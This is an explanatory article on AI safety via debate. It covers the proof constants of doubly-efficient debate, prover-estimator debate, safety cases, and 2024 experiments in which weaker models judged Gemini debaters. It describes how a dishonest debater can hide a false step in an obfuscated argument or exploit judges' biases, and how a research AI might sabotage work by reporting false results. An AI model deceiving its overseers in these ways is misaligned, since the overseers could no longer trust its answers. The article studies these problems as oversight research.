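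The protocol sets d to 150 × K, rounded up. When Bob stops the debate, the verifier takes r = 192 × d² × log 100 samples of human judgement, where log is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, this gives:

- d = 150
- d² = 22,500
- r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million samples

This number comes from the precision the proof requires. Alice loses if her probability differs from the raters' by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. To apply this test reliably, the verifier needs to estimate the raters' probability even more precisely, to within 1/1,200. The number of samples grows with the square of the precision, and 1,200² is already 1.44 million.

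An ordinary panel of raters would be far too imprecise. Suppose Alice's answer of 3/4 is exactly right and the verifier asks 100 people. The result falls within 0.17 percentage points of 75% only if exactly 75 of them say yes, which happens about 9% of the time. Alice would lose the other 91% of these disputes despite being honest.

Without debate, a person carrying out the plan makes at most one judgement per step. With these constants and K = 1, a debate that Bob stops saves human judgement only if the full computation would need more than about 20 million judgements. A meta-analysis that screened 5,000 studies for flaws would need about 5,000, so checking everything by hand would take far fewer judgements than the debate.

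Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to find the smallest workable number of ratings. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper textbook formula for sampling error, would reduce the 19.9 million to about 3.3 million. A different protocol might need far fewer, and a debate in which Bob raises no objection needs no ratings. But the theorem gives no reason to think that a handful would be enough when people disagree.

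The number of samples rises quickly with K. The plan with 100 judgements that must all be yes has K = 100, so the formula gives about 200 billion samples to replace those 100 judgements. Better constants would not solve this problem for plans of this type, because the number of samples grows with the square of the number of judgements. In general, the protocol saves human effort on long computations only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. A plan that averages over many studies may meet this condition, since no single judgement affects the result much, but a long argument in which every step must be correct will not.

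The honest debaters also need a lot of computing power. In the proof, Alice estimates each probability by sampling her own predictions of human judgement. For a computation of a million steps with K = 1, she needs about 80 million predictions per step. A language model could probably state each probability directly, but its answer would need to be about as accurate as the sampled estimate.

Irving also checked the main theorem in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The formal version uses different constants from the written proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal version's constants. The figure of 19.9 million therefore applies only to the written proof. The formal version also takes its random numbers from an outside source, whereas the debaters generate them together in the written protocol. According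 to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a description of the code, the formal version covers the protocol's correctness and counts only oracle queries towards its running time. It assumes slightly less about sensitivity to errors, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

Checking the proof by computer makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but it can't show that people or language models behave as the theorem assumes. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

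### When the AI proposes the solution

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an AI that has to come up with the plan itself instead of getting it from the researcher. The researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and tells the AI to write a plan, justify each step, and carry it out.

Alice first writes a proposed solution, which theorists call a witness, consisting of the plan and its justification. The two debaters then argue about a fixed set of instructions for checking it: go through every step of the plan, confirm that its justification is clearly correct, and then carry out the plan. They use the cross-examination protocol if human judgement is consistent and the protocol with stated probabilities if it varies. Bob can now object to a bad plan as well as to a mistake in carrying out a good one.

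This version extends the results to problems whose solutions a person could verify with enough time, even if no person could have found them. That makes it the closest to what developers would want from a very capable AI.

The table shows how the required resources grow, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the amount of memory it uses, and L is the length of a question to the oracle.

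| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving (Theorem 5.1) | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) | T log T | L log T | Constant |
| Varying judgement (Theorem 6.2) | K² T log T | K² + L log T | K² |
| AI's own solution, consistent judgement (Theorem 7.1) | T | L log T | Constant |
| AI's own solution, varying judgement (Theorem 7.2) | K² T log T | K² + L log T | K² |

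In the two protocols where the AI proposes the solution, the debater's computing time includes only the debate about it. The theorems assume that the honest debater already has a correct solution, however long it took to find. They therefore address whether a model can defend a good plan with a reasonable amount of computation, not whether it can find one.

When judgement is consistent, the constant is small, since the verifier asks at most one question per debate. The verifier needs an enormous number of questions only when judgement varies and it has to measure a probability, but the protocol for that case fits human raters better.

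### What the theorems assume

The theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy it can carry out with limited computing power. This means the debater with the true answer can always secure the larger expected reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a reason to train models by self-play in these games. But the theorems don't cover how a model learns, so they don't guarantee that training will find the strategy.

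Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI models of equal ability, one of them truthful. These protocols don't require equal ability, since the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but they do require a truthful debater. In the protocol for varying judgement, if Alice lies and Bob fails to object, the verifier accepts her answer without asking anyone. The reward for catching her gives Bob a reason to object, but he must also be able to do the computation.

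The most basic limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is that the argument must be one a person could check by reading all of it. An AI may reach its conclusions through reasoning that can't be written out in this form, or not at a manageable length. In their essay, Brown-Cohen and Irving respond to the objection that some AI reasoning can't be broken into steps that people can judge. They argue that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and that by a widely held thesis in computer science, one kind of computation can simulate another with only a polynomial increase in length.

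That increase can still be unmanageable. If the human version of an argument is as long as the cube of the AI's version, an argument of 10,000 steps becomes one of a trillion. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. Explaining the shortcut in human terms might take an argument about as long as the whole dataset. An honest debater could not write that out, so the guarantee would be useless in practice. Debaters could expand only the part of the argument they dispute, but this fails for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can tell which part is false.

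The theory also assumes that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems, and ask whether the results would hold if debaters could predict human judgement only approximately. Unless that can be shown, an honest debater could lose because it misjudged the raters, even if it understood the subject perfectly.

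Finally, human judgement may be wrong. Letting the oracle's answers vary accounts for disagreement among raters, but not for errors that most of them share, because the theory defines the right answer by the oracle's responses. If three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound caffeine study, an honest Alice has to give the probability of a flaw as 3/4, and Bob would beat her if she said the study was sound. In practice, the verifier's answers may also come from a model trained to imitate raters, which adds its own errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could tolerate an oracle that is wrong on a limited set of questions or on questions chosen at random.

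## What if nobody can find the flaw in a false argument?

A dishonest debater can win the basic form of debate by building an argument whose flaw neither side can find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this kept happening when people debated physics questions. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial fix. Under their rules, the honest debater only has to estimate how likely each step is to be wrong and doesn't need to know which one is. The rules protect the judge from obfuscated arguments, but they also reject many sound ones.

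### How to hide a false step

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. When debaters gave evasive answers, for example, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and then choose one to argue about next. This made the debate recursive, with debaters breaking a claim into subclaims, choosing one to break down further, and continuing until they reached something the judge could check. None of the rule changes stopped obfuscated arguments.

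A dishonest debater can build such an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should support the answer if the judge accepts it, and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

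Barnes and Christiano give a version in pure logic, in which Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, which has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false. Alice can split both claims again by a similar method, which always splits a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false.

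After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 claims, and only one is false. Bob, the honest debater, knows that F is false, so he knows one of the claims must be wrong, but he can only guess which. If he sends one claim to the judge, he has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

The judge can't just side with Bob, because an honest argument can look the same. Suppose Alice has made 1,024 true claims, and a dishonest Bob says that one of them is false but he can't tell which. If the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that all the claims are true or that exactly one is false, then checks ten at random and finds them all true, their confidence in Alice's argument rises from 50% to only 50.2%. They would have to check about 910 claims without finding a mistake to become 90% confident.

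A more natural example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob can quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which one, he could find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano doubt this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from Bob's.

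Barnes and Christiano's honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. One honest argument contained about 30 claims when the debaters had expanded less than half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it is unclear how often an expert opponent would fail to find them.

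They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. Random checking can do this if the argument is short, or if it would take many mistakes to make the conclusion false. Doubly-efficient debate relies on the argument being short, since Alice has to write out all of it and Bob must be able to check it, while prover-estimator debate relies on a false conclusion requiring many mistakes.

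### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

Alice, now the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. In earlier recursive debates Bob chose which subclaim to attack, but here Alice chooses, and she has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw produces a yes with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
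3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking into account how the earlier ones came out. Random draws with these probabilities mark each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule combines the results into a verdict on the claim.
5. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted. She loses if it differs in the other direction.
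6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 3 to 5 for higher stakes.
7. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draws.

The game is zero-sum, as in the original proposal. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but the probabilities he gives its subclaims imply only 0.6. If Alice said that 0.9 was too high, she gains 0.3 times the stake on average. If she said it was too low, she loses the same amount.

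Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says the main claim is certainly false. He gives the first subclaim a 1 in 10 chance of being false. If the draw marks it true, he gives the second a 1 in 9 chance, and so on. If the first nine come out true, he says the tenth is certainly false. Every set of draws therefore contains exactly one false subclaim, which is consistent with Bob saying the main claim is false.

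Alice then has to bet on a single subclaim. Bob's overall probability for each one is 0.9. If she bets that this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she earns nothing on average. Betting that it is too high also earns nothing on average, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

The growing stakes protect an honest Alice from a lying Bob. Suppose she is right about a claim, but Bob's probability for it is wrong by 0.8. He might keep his answers consistent by being wrong by only 0.4 on each subclaim, then 0.2 in the next round and 0.1 in the round after. Alice follows the subclaim on which he is most wrong. If the stakes double each time his error halves, he loses as much at the final human judgement as he would have lost if caught at the start.

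### What the theorem guarantees

This defence works only if Bob cannot shrink his error faster than the stakes grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho), which is lower for more stable arguments. If every subclaim's probability is wrong by at most some amount, the conclusion's probability is wrong by at most ρ times that amount. In the example above, ρ is 2.

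The first version of the paper, from June 2025, required ρ to be below 1. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported an error in that version's main theorem. The revised proof allows ρ to be larger than 1 and multiplies the stakes by ρ each round.

Under the theorem, if Alice's argument is stable and she knows the right answer to every subclaim, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit doesn't require a stable argument, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe.

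Together, the two parts mean that Alice does best by answering correctly, provided Bob responds to her strategy about as well as he can. In the revised proof, if stability and Alice's knowledge each fail on at most 1% of questions, she answers fewer than 5% incorrectly. To keep Bob's responses good enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice during training. Developers could also check whether training had worked by measuring Alice's average reward, which would fall below a known level if she could not find suitable arguments.

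However, the proof only shows that a fairly small strategy for Bob exists, not how to find it. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that need debate. Ordinary training would have to discover that strategy or something similar.

Bob's strategy is guaranteed to be fairly small only when each round has few subclaims. His strategy may use Alice's as a component, and the limit on its size includes a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a million, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a fixed, small number. They prove the result only on average over questions, so Bob may still lose some debates in which he is right.

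### Are real arguments stable enough?

Suppose the answer to the researcher's question about whether caffeine improves learning depends on nine subclaims, one for each study. In the formula, ρ depends on how many subclaims would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. The table gives ρ for three cases. The last column raises ρ to the fourth power, a rough estimate of how many debates training would need per useful signal if the argument had the same structure for four rounds.

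| How the conclusion depends on the nine subclaims | Errors needed to change it | ρ | Debates per useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must be true, and they are | 1 | 9 | 6,561 |
| Most must be true, and all nine are | 5 | 1.8 | About 10 |
| Most must be true, and only five are | 1 | 5 | 625 |

In the second case, five subclaims have to be wrong. If each is wrong 1% of the time, an average of 0.09 are wrong, so five or more can be wrong at most 1.8% of the time. In the first case, a single mistake is enough, and the new protocol is no better than picking subclaims at random. The third case is also a majority vote, but it is so close that each of the five supporting studies is decisive.

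Some real arguments resemble the second case. In a meta-analysis, scientists often remove one study at a time to see whether the result changes, and an argument that easily passes this test is probably quite stable. Mathematical proofs, contracts and programs are closer to the first case, because one false step, bad clause or security hole can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on evidence. For software, they suggest that Alice supply enough tests to make her case convincing even if Bob doubts any single test.

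Taking a vote among many independent pieces of evidence for each claim can make an unstable argument stable. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If nine studies all used the same faulty exam data, a wrong majority of five would be as likely as a single error. Anyone who uses this technique needs another way to establish independence, and a mistake about independence can make the result unsafe as well as less useful.

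*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the protocol, leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. In the discussion below the post, Barnes praised the formal work but said it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. A judge can always avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one, but she thought the hard part was telling them apart from honest arguments that are long and fragile. She didn't think the new protocol could do this for her original examples.

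This criticism seems right. If Alice's argument is honest but fragile, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each step. The new rules might therefore lead the judge to reject a true answer, whereas the risk under the old rules was that they would accept a false one. That makes debate safer, but developers would still need another way to supervise AI on questions where the judge rejects the answer.

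Irving added in the same discussion that the two debaters need similar knowledge and abilities. If Alice were a much stronger model than Bob, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't assess. Training two copies of one model would help, and so would letting Bob read Alice's reasoning.

### How little can the judge read?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to read very little of a debate. They called the minimum number of bits the judge must read the "debate query complexity". By their formula, 13 bits are enough for an argument of 1,024 elementary operations.

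They also proved that, for any problem efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to decide the original debate, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't improve on this result for the main class of problems they studied.

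A second method suits computations with only a few layers of operations. The debaters start from the final result and take turns choosing which input to trace back, until they reach a fact in the original question. The judge reads one choice per layer and then checks that fact.

Neither method solves the obfuscation problem, because the theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and so Bob can always find the wrong step. In Alice's 1,024-claim argument, however, he can only guess, so the judge would use 13 bits to check a claim that is almost certainly true. The result shows that a judge need not spend much time reading the debate if the debaters can find the mistakes. A bit also doesn't measure human effort, since answering one yes-or-no question about a study might take an expert all day.

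### Can one AI be enough?

Chen and colleagues do without an honest opponent by having a single AI prove its answer to the judge. This works only in special cases, two of which they studied.

In the first case, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a meta-analysis relies on 5,000 judgements and its result can change only if more than 1% of them are wrong. A dishonest prover would have to misreport more than 50 to change the result. If the judge checked 300 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be less than 5%.

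Random checks alone aren't enough, because the prover could give correct answers to the wrong questions. This is especially hard to detect when each question depends on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover commit to its list of questions and answers at the start by sending short summaries called checksums. The prover then has to prove that the list follows from the instructions and leads to the claimed result.

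In their most efficient protocol for robust computations, the number of questions the judge must ask the oracle depends on the share of errors the computation can tolerate, not on its length. The number is inversely proportional to that share, so a computation that can tolerate 1% errors requires ten times as many questions as one that can tolerate 10%. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Other versions also work against provers with unlimited computing power, but they require more work from the judge.

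Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle represents people, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer is not very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Like voting in prover-estimator debate, this doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. Alice's 1,024-claim argument isn't robust, because one false claim is enough to change the result.

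In the second case, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, a formula built from addition and multiplication with only small powers. The judge then needs to ask the oracle only one question, even if the computation is not robust. A database can be converted into this form, so the method might help check an AI's work on a large collection of documents. Nobody has shown that human judgement fits such a formula. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

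### What if the judge makes the same mistake every time?

All the debate protocols ultimately depend on human judgement. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, so they matter less than shared ones. But if a bias makes judges right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, the majority verdict of 130 debates will be wrong 99% of the time.

Alice can exploit such a bias in prover-estimator debate. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people rated every negatively worded claim as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can word them to take advantage of this. If Bob gives the true probabilities, the final human judgement will go against him. If he predicts the biased judgement instead, his probabilities may be inconsistent, which can earn Alice rewards.

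Irving answered that debate is a shortcut for a much larger process in which people examine every branch of the argument. If people's biases would make even that process unsafe, training with debate may produce an unsafe result too. He called the problem a big issue but thought better protocols might withstand some kinds of systematic error.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether deliberately adding rhetorical strategies gives one side an advantage in debates with known correct answers. It concludes that judges' biases undermine the method. It also cites earlier evidence that even trained judges make statistical errors, rely too much on an initial figure, and see past events as more predictable than they were. With such a judge, an honest debater could find the exact flaw in an argument and still lose because the judge doesn't recognise it.

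### What a debate safety case would have to prove

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. It uses prover-estimator debate as its example and makes four main claims:

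1. Training has made the AI good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will remain mostly honest while the company uses it, because debate training continues.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

Nobody has established any of these claims for a real system. The first requires training to find strong strategies, including ones the AI might prefer to avoid, but the theorems show only that good strategies exist. The second has the most theoretical support, but only for arguments that meet the protocol's conditions. Buhl and colleagues point out that research taste and plans may be hard to defend by deduction, which is a serious limitation for an AI that does research.

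The second claim also depends on the people and models that judge the debates. Buhl and colleagues need to limit how far human judgements systematically differ from reality, and how far the judgements of a model that imitates humans systematically differ from the human ones. They don't know how low these errors would have to be. They expect emotional and moral biases to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, but still expect cognitive biases and faulty reasoning.

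To support the third claim, the company would have to keep collecting good judgements as the AI's work changed. The fourth depends on which errors remain as well as how many. An AI that was wrong on a random 1% of tasks might be tolerable, but one that was wrong only when asked to test the safety of its successor would not be. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

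## What happened when weaker models judged stronger ones in 2024?

Debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, judges usually did about as well by answering alone, and sometimes better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, July 2024) reported these results for large language models (LLMs). It was Google DeepMind's first published experiment with debating language models, and its authors included Rohin Shah and Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of the doubly-efficient debate paper.

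Earlier experiments with language models had mostly used a single reading test, in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped weaker judge models on that test. They got 76% of answers right with debate and 54% without it, according to Quanta Magazine. But a very capable AI would also reason better and know more than its supervisors, and hiding a document from the judge doesn't imitate that. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model.

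### Sandwiching: how to test oversight before it is needed

Nobody could test debate on a superhuman AI in 2024, so the researchers used a simplified version of an experimental design called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022. The design needs a model that is better at some task than one group of people but worse than another. The first group works with the model and tries to match the second group's performance. For example, if a model knows more medicine than most people but less than doctors, researchers can ask lay people to get good medical answers out of it and ask doctors to mark the results. The lay people are in the same position as anyone supervising a superhuman AI, but the doctors can tell whether the supervision worked.

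Bowman and colleagues tried a very simple form of supervision, in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering questions. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it.

Kenton and colleagues chose questions with known answers, so they needed no experts to mark the results, and they used language models as judges because this was cheaper and faster than hiring people. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, did the arguing. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Far more capable models have since replaced all four, so the results describe that generation of models.

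### Nine tasks and three kinds of advantage

The researchers used 1,152 questions, 128 from each of nine tasks. They made about 5 million calls to the models because they tested many combinations of judge, method and setting. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would average 50%.

The tasks fell into three types:

- In the three extractive tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. One used long science-fiction stories and another used Wikipedia articles. The third used graduate-level science questions from a set called GPQA, and gave the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer.
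- In the five closed tasks, there was no article. These tasks included the GPQA questions without the explanations, general exam questions, and TruthfulQA, the set of questions meant to draw out false answers. In a mathematics task, the judge had to choose between two short programs for solving a school word problem. In a logic task, it had to choose between two chains of reasoning, one of which was false because the researchers had swapped "is" and "is not".
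- The single multimodal task used college-level questions with images, which both the judge and the debaters could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the four models that could read images, so in the multimodal task it judged copies of itself. This task therefore could not show whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

### How the judge got its help

In a debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, called Alice and Bob, defended opposite answers over three rounds:

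1. Alice and Bob wrote their opening arguments without seeing each other's.
2. Each read the other's opening and criticised its biggest flaws.
3. Each replied to the other's criticisms.
4. The judge read the whole exchange and picked an answer.

Each turn had a limit of 150 words. For every turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four versions and picked the one it rated most persuasive (best-of-4 sampling). The debaters could also reason privately before arguing, and the judge did not see this reasoning. In the extractive tasks, software checked whether each quoted passage appeared word for word in the article and marked it verified or unverified.

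In consultancy, one AI argued for one answer and the judge asked it questions. The researchers ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once the wrong one. They intended this to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Julian Michael, who worked on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the study's experiment with human debaters was the first to use consultancy as a baseline for debate.

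In direct question answering, the judge answered without help from a stronger model. For the extractive tasks, the researchers tested the judge both with and without the article.

Debate and consultancy both force an AI to defend an answer it may think is wrong. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Roger argued that this could work even with an AI that might be scheming against its developers, as long as the developers trained it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer and its opponent has to defend the other.

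The researchers built the open versions from existing consultancies and debates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each question directly, giving it the article in the extractive tasks, and treated its answer as the one it would choose to defend. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had defended that answer. For open debate, they labelled whichever debater had defended it as the protagonist.

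Because of this shortcut, the judge read the same transcripts in debate and open debate, so its overall accuracy had to be almost identical in the two. The judge also was not told that anyone had chosen a side. In consultancy, its instructions said that the consultant might be defending either the correct or the incorrect answer. It might have accepted the consultant's answer more often if told that the consultant had chosen that answer as the correct one.

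### Where debate helped

The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without access to the article in the extractive tasks. Kenton and colleagues counted a difference as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. They calculated it by comparing the two methods on the same questions and shuffling the results 10,000 times, as they explain in the NeurIPS conference version of their paper.

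| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks | Multimodal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The extractive results are the clearest success for debate. Every judge except the weakest did better after reading a debate than when it answered without the article. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article. Kenton and colleagues concluded that even a weak model uses information better when it reads it directly than when it gets it through a debate.

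How much this matters depends on whether the judge could realistically read the source. A supervisor who can read an article in a few minutes has little reason to rely on a debate instead. But nobody has time to check thousands of pages of contracts, so the comparison without the article is more relevant there. Even then, the benefit of debate may come mostly from the verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues raised this concern about the science-fiction stories, and pointed out that supervisors of a very capable AI may not have such a reliable way to check its evidence.

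The closed tasks are a better test of whether debate can make up for a difference in ability. Kenton and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Of those two, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared four judges. Even if debate made no difference to any of them, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one p-value that low, assuming the comparisons were independent.

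The multimodal result is even less informative. With only 128 questions, a score of about 70% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate benefit.

### Why beating consultancy proves little

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, which researchers had previously shown only for the science-fiction stories. The multimodal result is less certain. In the main text, they describe consultancy as significantly worse than the other methods on that task, but in an appendix they report low p-values for debate against consultancy on every task except that one.

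Consultancy is also easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%. A sceptical judge does no better if its scepticism is unrelated to the truth. For example, a judge that believes the consultant 80% of the time, whichever answer the consultant defends, scores 80% when that answer is correct and 20% when it is wrong, which averages 50%.

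A consultant can therefore make a judge less accurate than it would have been alone. Suppose a judge scores 70% by itself. With a consultant, it trusts its own opinion on 60% of questions and believes the consultant on the other 40%. Its expected score is then:

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%

Now suppose the same judge reads a debate in which the arguments cancel out, so it gives the answers it would have given alone and scores 70%. Debate would beat consultancy by eight points without having given the judge any useful information. To show that debate adds such information, researchers have to compare it with the judge answering alone, and on the closed tasks debate had little or no advantage over that baseline.

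The instructions may also have widened the gap. The researchers told consultants that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". They also told debaters to persuade the judge, but did not give them this line. If the line made consultants more willing to mislead, some of debate's advantage came from the difference in instructions.

### What if the AI chooses its side?

When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose its answer, it was usually right. A judge could therefore score well by always agreeing with it, which makes accuracy harder to interpret. The table shows how often the AI chose correctly, which is also the score of a judge who always agrees. The last column assumes a judge who catches half of the AI's wrong choices, and shows what share of the right choices that judge could also reject before scoring below one who always agrees.

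| Task type | AI's choice correct (score for always agreeing) | Right choices the judge can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 88% | 6.8% |
| Closed | 84% | 9.5% |
| Multimodal | 71% | 20.4% |

For example, the AI would choose wrongly on 16 out of 100 closed questions. A judge that caught 8 of these mistakes would score 8 points higher than one that always agreed with the AI, but it would lose that gain if it also rejected 8 of the 84 right answers.

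A judge can therefore score well and still be useless for training. A judge that always agrees with the AI scores 84% on closed tasks, but it rewards every answer, right or wrong, so the AI has no reason to change. A judge that accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would score only about 77%, but right answers would be twice as likely to be rewarded as wrong ones, so training would push the AI towards the truth.

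Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant chose the right or wrong answer, so they scored highly when it was right and poorly when it was wrong. Training an AI on these verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than in consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much better when it was wrong.

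The opponent in open debate seems to have helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, and did more than make them suspicious. A judge tossing a coin would catch half of the wrong choices but also reject half of the right ones. The judges in open debate improved on wrong choices while losing only a little accuracy on right ones. This is the most encouraging result in the study for anyone who wants to use debate in training.

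Debate did less well on overall accuracy. On the extractive tasks, judges scored higher in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, but weaker judges did worse with open debate. The AI chose the right answer most of the time, so debate's small loss in accuracy in those cases affected many more questions than its large gain when the AI chose the wrong answer.

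Judges were also worse at catching a wrong answer that the consultant had chosen than one that the researchers had assigned to it, as in ordinary consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggested that this was because the questions Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers at random make supervision look easier than it would be in practice, when a model defends its own mistakes.

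In the discussion below the team's online post, also called *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger questioned the results. He asked whether an AI trained to be as convincing as possible would still do best by defending the answer it thought was true. The experiment couldn't test this, because Gemini made its choices when answering the questions directly, with no judge to persuade. An AI trained to win might choose whichever answer was easier to argue convincingly. Roger acknowledged that testing this would probably require training the models.

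Kenton and colleagues also did not test the fully open debate proposed in 2018, in which each AI chooses its own answer and both may defend the same one. They thought this format might make judges more accurate. In their version, whenever the protagonist chose the correct answer, its opponent had to argue for a false one.

### Do more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate?

If debate works, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more skilful. To test this, Kenton and colleagues held 512 contests between five debaters: the four models and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that used best-of-4 sampling. Each contest consisted only of opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. They used the results to give each debater an Elo rating, a measure of skill best known from chess. On their scale, a debater with a 100-point lead should win about 61% of the time, and one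 with a 500-point lead about 91%.

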